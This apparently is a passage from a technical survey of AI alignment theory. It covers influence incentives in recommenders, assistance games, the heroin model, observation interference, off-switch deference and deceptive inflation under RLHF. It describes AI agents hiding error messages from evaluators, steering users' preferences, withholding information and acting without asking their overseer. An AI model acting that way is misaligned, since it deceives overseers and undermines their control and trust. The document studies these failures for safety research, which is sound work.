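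However, the agent no longer gets credit for any gain made through the human, good or bad. Holtman illustrates the size of this loss in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a critique of an earlier design of this kind. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click a cat post 50% of the time and a panda post 40% of the time, but clicking one panda post makes them like pandas so much that they click every panda post that follows. Five cat posts earn an expected 0.97 clicks and five panda posts earn 2. If the agent leaves out the change in the user, it scores the panda posts at 0.66 and shows cats. This protects someone from a manipulative feed, but the same calculation would give a good teacher no credit for making a pupil love a subject.

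Leaving out a channel can also make an agent ignore warnings. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised an earlier version of the idea, which Chris Olah had proposed. A reply to the post describes an AI that sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. A human presses a button if the coin came up heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if the human presses the button, a staple is worth 1 if not, and anything else is worth 0. After tails, the AI should make a staple. But it has to treat the button as if it hadn't seen the coin, so it values a paperclip at $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and a staple at 0.5, makes the paperclip and gets nothing. An agent like this would ignore early signs that a person was about to change their mind. A default that starts from what the agent currently observes can avoid the mistake, but holding $Z$ at its present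 value can't.

The calculation also requires designers to have a causal diagram of the person, some way of observing psychological states, and a moral decision about which parts of the person to protect. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't reveal how much of an action's effect travels through $Z$, because nobody ever sees the action change everything else while $Z$ follows the default. The agent has to estimate the effect through $Z$ in a simulation.

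### Influence without an incentive

Removing an agent's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them. In the recommender diagram, *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from the user's influenced opinions to the score, but the arrow from posts to those opinions remains. If every available post changes people's minds, the recommender will change them whichever posts it chooses.

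Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a requirement they call stability, which means that unintended influence must be unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live among influences pulling in many directions. They also point out that stability is hard to prove and that earlier designs relied on it without saying so.

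Their own simulation lacks stability. Recommenders showed 10 types of article to 10 types of user, and each user became slightly more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. With path-specific scoring, users' preferences drifted less than with ordinary scoring, accuracy was not meaningfully lower, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even with random recommendations. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they like, which in this simulation narrows their tastes whether or not the recommender has an incentive to change them.

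Armstrong and Gorman argue in their critique that the manipulation itself can return. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for a new player and earns money when the player buys weapons. If a skilled opponent wins with a flashy, expensive weapon, the player overrates it and buys one, although a plain longsword is just as good. To prevent this, the designers tell the system to predict purchases as if the player still had their original ranking of the weapons.

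This works when the flashy weapon is another sword. The player learns how to use a sword from either opponent, so only the ranking differs between the two matches, and the system predicts that a player with the original ranking will buy the cheaper sword. But if the flashy weapon is a mace, the player who loses to it both overrates maces and learns how to use one. The system then has to predict what a player who knows how to use a mace but kept the original ranking would buy, and its data include no such player. The data are equally consistent with rankings driving purchases and with knowledge driving them. If the system learns that knowledge drives them, replacing the ranking doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps matching new players with opponents who carry maces.

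The researchers behind the diagrams agreed that an agent may influence something as a side effect without having an incentive to, and said they had renamed their concept an "instrumental control incentive" to make that clear. Armstrong thought the problem was more serious, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. Holtman suggested treating the player's knowledge, and any other channel that turned up, in the same way as the ranking. Each addition makes the system worse at its job, and eventually picking opponents at random would be simpler.

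This problem is likely to be worse with Ruth than with a game, because what she wants, what she knows, whom she trusts and how she feels all change together, and a system trained on real people will rarely see one of them change without the others. *Agent Incentives* suggests estimating original preferences by offering each post individually. Holtman points out that learning from one post per user would leave a real recommender with very little data.

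### Later designs

More recent work uses the diagrams to design agents without particular incentives. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines an agent that obeys requests to shut down and ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed. Such an agent can't keep the human ignorant of a reason to switch it off. It can still influence the human's mood, preferences and instructions about other matters, or make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do more harm than good.

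*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead shortens the agent's horizon. Training rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, and never for what actually happens later. The paper uses the path rule to prove that this agent has an incentive to control only the present state and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to spend months making its overseer easier to please. The overseer's judgement must not depend on how the action turned out, because that would restore the path from the action through its later effects to the reward.

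The agent still has a reason to make the overseer *think* that an action will turn out well, and it can do this in one step by telling users what they want to hear. It will also fail to learn good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper proposes the method for AI with strongly superhuman abilities and does not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, on the view that their mistakes did limited damage.

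Hudson's transformation relies on a similarly short horizon, and the paper leaves open which date's preferences an agent should serve. Any path-based design for Ruth must settle this before anyone can draw the diagram, because her wants today and her wants next year are separate circles in it, and the agent can influence only one of them.

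## Bayesian models: agents that misread or mislead the person they help

A designer could tell the agent that Ruth's wants are a fixed fact and that its job is to discover them, as in direct learning. An agent that believes this sees nothing to gain from changing them. But it can observe only her behaviour, so it also needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may conclude that she has always wanted to be drugged, and drug her. Even if the assumption is right, the agent may gain by controlling what she sees.

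### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced what is now the standard model of such an agent, the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$ from the start. The robot begins with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities by watching the human. If the human wants coffee, the robot's goal is for the human to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. Neither player can change $\theta$, so the robot's goal is uninfluenceable in the sense of the earlier proofs.

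The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with every $\theta$ equally likely and assumed the human chose as if working alone would estimate $\theta$ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot can infer that they are nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

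### The heroin model

In *Heroin model*, Armstrong describes an AI that treats human preferences as an unchangeable fact and still ends up forcing heroin on someone. The AI can force heroin on a person ($F$) or leave them alone ($\neg F$). The person may then strongly seek heroin, seek it, be indifferent, avoid it or strongly avoid it. These reactions hardly affect anyone's utility, but the AI uses them as evidence of what the person wants. In fact, the person will strongly seek more heroin after a forced dose and moderately avoid it if left alone.

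The AI considers five simple utility functions, from $U(--)$ for someone who strongly prefers to avoid heroin to $U(++)$ for someone who strongly prefers to have it. It also considers twenty compound ones, in which the preference depends on what the AI does. Under $U(++,-)$, for example, the person strongly prefers heroin if the AI forces it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. The AI assumes the person is rational, so each utility function implies exactly one reaction to each of the AI's actions.

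| Candidate | Reaction if forced | Reaction if left alone | Utility of forcing | Utility of leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U(--)$ | Strongly avoids | Strongly avoids | −2 | 2 |
| $U(-)$ | Avoids | Avoids | −1 | 1 |
| $U(++)$ | Strongly seeks | Strongly seeks | 2 | −2 |
| $U(++,-)$ | Strongly seeks | Avoids | 2 | 1 |

At first the AI knows little about people, but its designers have told it that they tend to think heroin is bad. It gives $U(--)$ and $U(-)$ a probability of 0.45 each and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other candidates. Even if all of that 0.1 went to $U(++)$, the candidate most favourable to forcing, the expected utilities would be

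$$\mathbb{E}(U \mid F) = 0.45(-2) + 0.45(-1) + 0.1(2) = -1.15$$

$$\mathbb{E}(U \mid \neg F) = 0.45(2) + 0.45(1) + 0.1(-2) = 1.15$$

So the AI leaves the person alone.

Now suppose that, before acting, the AI learns exactly how people react to heroin. This rules out all the simple candidates, because each predicts the same reaction whether or not the AI forces the drug on the person. Only $U(++,-)$ predicts both reactions correctly, so its probability rises to 1. Forcing heroin is now worth 2 and leaving the person alone is worth 1, so the AI forces it.

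The AI wrongly assumes that the person is rational. A forced dose of heroin overrides what a person wants, so anyone would seek more afterwards, and the craving isn't evidence of their earlier preferences. An AI that knew this would learn only that people left alone avoid heroin. It would then assign $U(-)$ a probability of at least 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Forcing the dose would be worth at most −0.45, and leaving the person alone would be worth 1.

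More observation can't correct the mistake, because a rational person with complicated wants behaves the same way as a person whose wants the drug has overwritten. The AI became dangerous because it learned to predict people better. The example also bears on Christiano's argument that an agent gains nothing by pressing someone for an answer. Armstrong's AI can predict exactly what reaction it will produce, but it wrongly treats that reaction as evidence of what the person wants.

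### Taylor's objection

The AI's decision to force heroin depends on comparing the 2 and the 1 in the last row of the table. In the comments on *Heroin model*, Jessica Taylor objected that nothing the person does can justify that comparison. The person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on them. Their behaviour, with or without a forced dose, shows how they rank the options they have in that situation, but not whether they would rather be forced or left alone.

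Suppose the person's utility is $U_1$ if the AI forces heroin on them and $U_2$ otherwise. Someone with $U_1 - 1000$ in place of $U_1$ would behave in exactly the same way, but forcing heroin on them would be worth −998 instead of 2. If the AI knew which person it was dealing with, it would force heroin on the first and leave the second alone, but it can't tell them apart. Armstrong's twenty-five candidates don't happen to include a function like the second person's. With a wider list, what the AI does would depend on its prior, which someone would have to specify.

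Another commenter gave a case in which the second kind of preference is quite natural: a drug whose only effect is to cure its own very unpleasant withdrawal symptoms. An addict has good reason to keep taking it, but nobody has a reason to want the first dose.

Taylor also described evidence that could settle the comparison. Suppose forcing heroin always causes some event that the person can also influence. A rational person who is better off in the heroin branch would try to cause the event, and one who is worse off would try to prevent it. If the person does neither, the AI should conclude that the branches are about equally good, which removes its reason to force heroin.

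Armstrong replied that any comparison between utility functions requires a common scale, and that a rule for setting one might also settle comparisons between the two branches. Armstrong had intended a strong craving to count as evidence of a high reward. Taylor asked why it wasn't equally good evidence of a very low reward for going without heroin, and Armstrong agreed this was a good point. Taylor added that an addict might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could supply, in which case the drug would have made their preferences harder to satisfy.

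Armstrong suggested that after giving someone heroin, the AI could offer the addict more for saying "yes" when asked whether their true goal was some convenient goal $r$. This step looks weak because a rational addict would say "yes" whatever their goal was, so an AI that assumed rationality would learn nothing from the answer. Taylor predicted that any precise version of the argument would have a visible flaw, probably because $r$ and $r - 1000$ lead to the same behaviour.

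### How the scale of a utility decides which person the agent prefers

The choice of scale also matters for an agent that may openly change what people want. Suppose its goal is to maximise whichever utility function Ruth agrees to. It can achieve a utility of 60 if she wants to be a nurse, 80 if she wants only to collect stamps and 99 if she wants only the drug, so it prefers to make her an addict.

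Subtracting 50 from every outcome on the drug scale wouldn't change how an agent serves someone who already wanted the drug, since that person's ranking of outcomes stays the same. But the best result available from an addict would then be 49, so the agent would prefer to turn Ruth into a stamp collector. The amount subtracted is arbitrary and wouldn't matter if the agent couldn't influence her, but here it determines whether she becomes an addict or a stamp collector.

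Armstrong considered using this sensitivity as a test for manipulation. If small changes to the scales would make an agent produce a person with different values, the designers would know that something was wrong. But the agent could make Ruth agree to whatever it suggests, and then suggest the utility function that scores highest. It would want to do this under many different scales, so the test would show little sensitivity and the agent would pass.

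Taylor's objection refutes the claim that an agent like the one in the heroin model *will* force heroin on people. The agent still *may*, depending on its prior, and observing people's reactions can't correct that prior. Treating Ruth's wants as fixed doesn't protect her if the agent is wrong about how her behaviour reflects them.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills and biases. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation can't recover $R$, because every possible $R$ fits the behaviour when combined with some $p$.

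Someone who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting it. They may just as well hate coffee and always fail to avoid it, or drink it by reflex and want nothing at all. If an agent has no assumption about which explanation is right, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its regret (how far its result falls short of the best achievable one) at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

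Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do when several fit the evidence, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the person's goal and their competence takes only a few extra symbols, so the coffee-hater is about as simple as the coffee-lover. The reflex account is among the simplest because it doesn't separate wants from mistakes. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations like these are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that any account people would find sensible is considerably more complex.

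The agent therefore needs normative assumptions, the paper's term for assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. People make them about each other all the time. Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice has strong cards at poker and bets against Bob, who is acting very confidently. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She makes the same bet in both cases, but her reasoning differs. An observer who could inspect the steps in her reasoning and understood what each one referred to could tell the cases apart.

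Another appendix develops the heroin model. An AI can leave a person alone or override their behaviour so that they pursue some other goal. It gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the view that the new goal is what the person really wants in that situation. The value of overriding them is

$$\varepsilon \times (\text{score by the new goal}) + (1-\varepsilon) \times (\text{score by the original goal})$$

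Suppose that leaving Ruth alone is worth 60, an easy new goal would score 100, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. If the change lowered her score on her original goal to 10, overriding her would be worth $1 + 9.9 = 10.9$, so the AI wouldn't do it. If the change lowered that score only to 59.8, overriding her would be worth about 60.2, so the AI would do it. With these numbers, the AI's small doubt protects her from serious harm but not from small adjustments.

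The AI has a stronger reason to intervene if Ruth makes mistakes, because it could raise her score on her original goal by making her pursue that goal perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from anyone irrational. They acknowledge that their model has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination, and so can't represent what would be wrong with this.

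### Assistants that limit what the person sees

Now suppose the agent has a correct model of Ruth and shares her goal exactly, but each of them sees only part of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether such an agent would ever have a reason to reduce what the human can see. They say an action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human strictly more information.

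In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, a software package, on a machine that keeps no log. The installation has a 50% chance of success. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does nothing and both get 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success, for an expected value of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its own errors. The paper proves that if the assistant knows nothing the human doesn't, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant never interferes.

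This changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. It can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The best it can do is remove the incompatible ones. If one of four available versions is compatible, removing the other three raises the success rate of a human choosing at random from 25% to 100%. Emmons and colleagues use this example to prove that in some games *every* optimal pair of strategies includes interference.

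Interference here helps the human, and it isn't clear that it misleads them. If they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can learn something from the shortened list that they couldn't learn from the full one. The paper therefore also defines interference for a whole strategy, taking into account what the human can infer from knowing that strategy, and proves that some optimal strategy always avoids interference in this sense. It also proves that a human who knows the assistant's strategy can keep well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant hides things, which is why it uses the term "interference" instead of "deception". Few users of a real assistant know its strategy in that much detail.

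If the assistant can send unlimited messages without penalty, it never needs to remove anything from the list to tell the human what it knows. But reading messages takes time, and the human may not understand them.

An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example, a human is choosing between two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors, and the human only slightly prefers one of them. The assistant wants to know whether the human prefers machines with graphics processors, because it will later have to make that choice for them. So it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which one the human picks. The human could instead signal the preference through an agreed code, such as picking the left machine to mean "graphics", but people don't normally choose computers that way. If the human and the assistant can exchange messages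 freely, the trick is unnecessary. This case is much closer to ordinary deception than the shortened list is, even though the assistant is acting for the human's benefit.

The last reason for interference is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person usually picks the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value. Suppose one of two command settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values. A short summary says only which setting is better, so the reader can expect that setting to be worth 4 on average. The results below are for one level of rationality in the model.

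| What the assistant shows | Choice the human faces | Chance of picking the better setting | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 or 0 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, half the time | 1 or 0 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, the other half | 7 or 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual averages 3.86, slightly less than the summary, so the assistant withholds it. The paper proves that for any level of rationality short of perfect, the best assistant in some game interferes for this reason. The result depends on the Boltzmann model, in which people are careless when little is at stake. The manual's length, the more familiar reason for preferring a summary, doesn't affect the calculation.

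In one simulation, a human chose among five products whose value depended partly on qualities only the human saw and partly on qualities the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products. When it had no private information, hiding any product lowered the average payoff, but hiding became more beneficial the more it knew. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself. This is a mild version of Armstrong and Mindermann's case, in which a robot takes control from an irrational person.

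### Acting without asking

An assistant with private information may also bypass the human. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting files and can run it, ask the human first or shut itself down. Only the human knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

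| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking, which never does much damage, and asks only about the newer code, for an average of $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. So a rational human and an assistant with the same goal do best when the assistant sometimes leaves the human no chance to switch it off.

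An assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows. But Garber and colleagues prove that the best assistant can defer less often when the human is given some extra information, or when the two can exchange a limited number of messages. Designers who add a status display to keep people in charge could therefore make the assistant defer less.

These theorems describe optimal play, which is hard to achieve. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant trained with a standard method gave a simulated human no help. The experimenters had to extend AlphaZero, a program that plans by searching ahead, to games with a hidden reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning methods for games that the two players repeat many times. In the long run, these methods guarantee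 about 63% of what the best joint plan would have earned, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The assistant that switches logging on receives the true payoff, whatever the human thinks of its work. Many language models learn from human ratings instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of records of a model's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the model is then trained to score highly on it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what a model learns this way when people see only part of each record.

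In this model, an evaluator sees an observation, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares records by how good they are on average under that belief. The standard method assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If a given course of events always produces the same observation, then even with unlimited comparisons the method favours the policy that *looks* best to the evaluator.

Suppose an agent can install a package openly, install it with error messages hidden, or skip the job. An installation succeeds half the time. In this invented example, a success is worth 5, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to fix, and skipping 0. A successful installation always produces a message. An evaluator who sees a blank log thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or skipped the job.

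| Policy | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install openly | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 0 | **1.25** |
| Skip the job | 0 | −2.5 |

Training favours hiding the errors. With these numbers, that would change only if the evaluator thought there was at least an 80% chance that a blank log concealed a failure.

An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent prints a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator usually takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print the log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

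They call these failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. Let $J$ be a policy's true expected value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its expected value as the evaluator sees it. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates outcomes, respectively. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than those of the policy that maximizes $J$. It shows overjustification if its $E^-$ and $J$ are both lower than those of that policy.

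Their main theorem is that when the best-looking policy isn't truly best and the truly best policy isn't best-looking, the best-looking one must show at least one of these failures. The reason is short. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$.

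The theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation and that the evaluator doesn't know the agent's policy. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would judge it correctly without observing anything. The model also leaves out agents that describe their own results, such as an asset manager that reports gains while losing money. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from the same gap between true and observed value, in cases where evaluators lack the time or capacity to check an agent's full record.

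### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Designers could try to correct the feedback by taking the evaluator's beliefs into account, but Lang and colleagues prove that even a perfect model of those beliefs may not be enough. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden, and the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely. Even designers who know this can infer only the average value of the two cases from the feedback. If the average is 5, each could be worth 5, or success with errors hidden could be worth 1,005 and open success −995. As with Taylor's 1,000 points, the person would behave identically under either pair of values, but an agent trained on the second pair would hide errors.

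The theorem shows that, apart from a constant added to all the values, the feedback leaves open only changes that average to zero under every belief the evaluator might form. In the example with the long log, no such change exists, so the feedback determines everything but the constant. In cases like that, a small error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the values. In four simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy. A version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though the authors attribute one of those successes to luck.

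Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible course of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of a few features that matter to the evaluator. For the robotic hand that only appeared to hold a ball, the features might be "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand has grasped the ball". If the evaluator approves because they believe the hand grasped the ball, the designers should attribute the approval to grasping, not to what the hand actually did.

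The evaluator's approval of one video fixes only the combined value of the two features, because the evaluator believes both are present. A second video, in which the evaluator can see that the hand is near the ball but hasn't grasped it, fixes the value of being near. Subtracting that from the combined value gives the value of grasping. Lang and Forré prove that the uncertainty disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to separate every combination of features that can occur.

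The designers don't need to know the evaluator's exact features either. They can use a broader set if the evaluator's features are weighted sums of the features in that set, in a way that also matches the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest taking this broader set from the internals of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they leave testing the idea to future work.

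## Models of changing preferences: which of a person's wants should count

The assistance game gives the human a fixed $\theta$ that neither player can change. Real people's wants change, partly because of the systems that serve them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of fixed wants and ask what an agent should then maximise.

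In their first example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If training rewarded the assistant for her eventual satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly and truly content. The Alice who made the first request would be horrified, and an instruction to satisfy "Alice's preferences" doesn't specify whether to follow her earlier or later preferences.

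### A decision process with changing rewards

The usual mathematical model of an agent's choices, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a single reward function that rates each step. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is a set of "cognitive states". A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything in the person's head that affects how they rate events, including preferences, moods and beliefs, because current methods of learning rewards from people can't separate these. $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that the next world state is $s'$ and the next cognitive state is $\theta'$, given the current states $s$ and $\theta$ and the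 agent's action $a$, so the action can change both.

Each cognitive state has one reward function $R_\theta$, which can rate any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. Someone sober can therefore rate what happens to them when drunk.

A process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

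for every $\theta$ that the person could reach. $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the agent plans for. Without ambiguity, designers can use the policy that all the person's possible selves agree on. With it, they have to decide whose ratings count. Once they have decided, Carroll and colleagues prove, the problem turns back into an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward. The mathematics is then routine, but it gives no help with the decision.

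### Bob

A recommender can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

| Who rates the step | Recommender does nothing | Recommender shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The two ratings for showing the content come from the paper's discussion of Bob, and the ratings for doing nothing come from a second example in the appendix, which Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical. Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even at times when he would have come to like it, while converted Bob always wants it, even at times when he would have stopped believing. Their best policies are opposites, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

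Suppose the designers score each step by the wants Bob has at that step. This "real-time" objective sounds fair, since the Bob of that moment is the one who lives through it. Over $H$ steps, leaving him alone earns $10H$. Converting him costs 100 at the first step, while he still objects, and earns 100 at each later one:

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Convert Bob |
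|---|---|---|
| 1 step | **10** | −100 |
| 2 steps | **20** | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | **100** |

The incentive to convert Bob therefore first appears at a horizon of three steps and grows as the horizon lengthens. Another table in the appendix lists influencing him as optimal at every horizon. That is correct if his *final* wants are used to score every step, but it contradicts the paper's account of the real-time objective.

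Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward per step after the change exceeds the best average without it, the agent has an incentive to make the change whenever the horizon is long enough. This is because the gain recurs at every later step and eventually outweighs any reward lost in making the change. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

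The total adds one Bob's ratings to another's, which requires a common scale, and Taylor showed in his objection to the heroin model how hard such a scale is to justify. This weakens a reply that a defender of the objective could make, that if the numbers are right, Bob really does gain from becoming a conspiracy theorist. The two Bobs can't settle the question by adjusting their own ratings either. If natural Bob protected himself by rating the first exposure at −10,000, converted Bob could respond by raising his 100, and neither would have a reason to stop.

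### Scoring everything by the wants at the start

If the designers use Bob's initial wants throughout, the recommender leaves him alone. The same rule kept the present-wants agent from drugging Ruth, but its drawback is worse here. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the recommender arrives, it keeps showing him the content, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every month may not help, because if the recommender has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one. The same researchers describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and so keeps encouraging them after he might have begun to question them.

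An agent that scores everything by someone's initial wants can still have an incentive to change those wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. Left to himself, he doesn't pursue it, and he would come to hate it if he did. An assistant that scores by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable and each step is worth −10 by his new wants. The real-time objective would have left Derek alone, but it treats Bob badly, while the initial-wants objective protects natural Bob.

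### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives, most of which correspond to something that designers already use or have proposed.

| Objective | Whose wants score each step | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converts Bob if the horizon exceeds two steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob at any horizon, because his earlier objections don't count |
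| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps a converted Bob converted; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Pushes Derek into poetry; gives up on helping people's wants improve beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, with a ban on altering how their wants develop | Often allows only inaction |
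| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait; can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers select | The designers may select badly; selecting Derek's ambition makes him a poet |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

They compare the usual way of training language models on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

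ParetoUD is one of the paper's own proposals. The letters "UD" stand for unambiguous desirability: every reachable self must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This allows influence that everyone the person might become would welcome. With Bob, natural Bob vetoes everything except inaction.

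The paper works through five examples and labels each result acceptable, unacceptable or hard to judge, adding that readers may disagree. Only ParetoUD and the constrained objective never receive an "unacceptable" label, and in nearly every example they avoid it by choosing inaction.

A second example, with the same numbers as Bob's, shows why a cleverer formula might not help. Diana is tired and on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, and she rates these nudges at −100. Once she is energised, she rates them at 100 and wants the trainer to keep giving them even when she is tired. Many people would side with energised Diana and with natural Bob. But the two cases have the same states, actions and rewards, so any general rule that protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but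 they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information from real people, especially as reward numbers.

The paper's examples are tiny, and they assume that the designers know every reward function and how each action changes it. This assumption suits the paper's purpose because it rules out ignorance about people as the cause of the failures. Examples this simplified can prove that failures are possible, but they can't show how often failures would occur.

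### How the horizon changes the incentive

Shortening the planning horizon, as MONA does, makes some influence impossible. A recommender can't addict someone in one step, so a system that plans only one step ahead never learns to do it. A shorter horizon also removes the incentive for some influence that is still possible. For example, the system can convert Bob in one step, but it needs three steps to gain from doing so.

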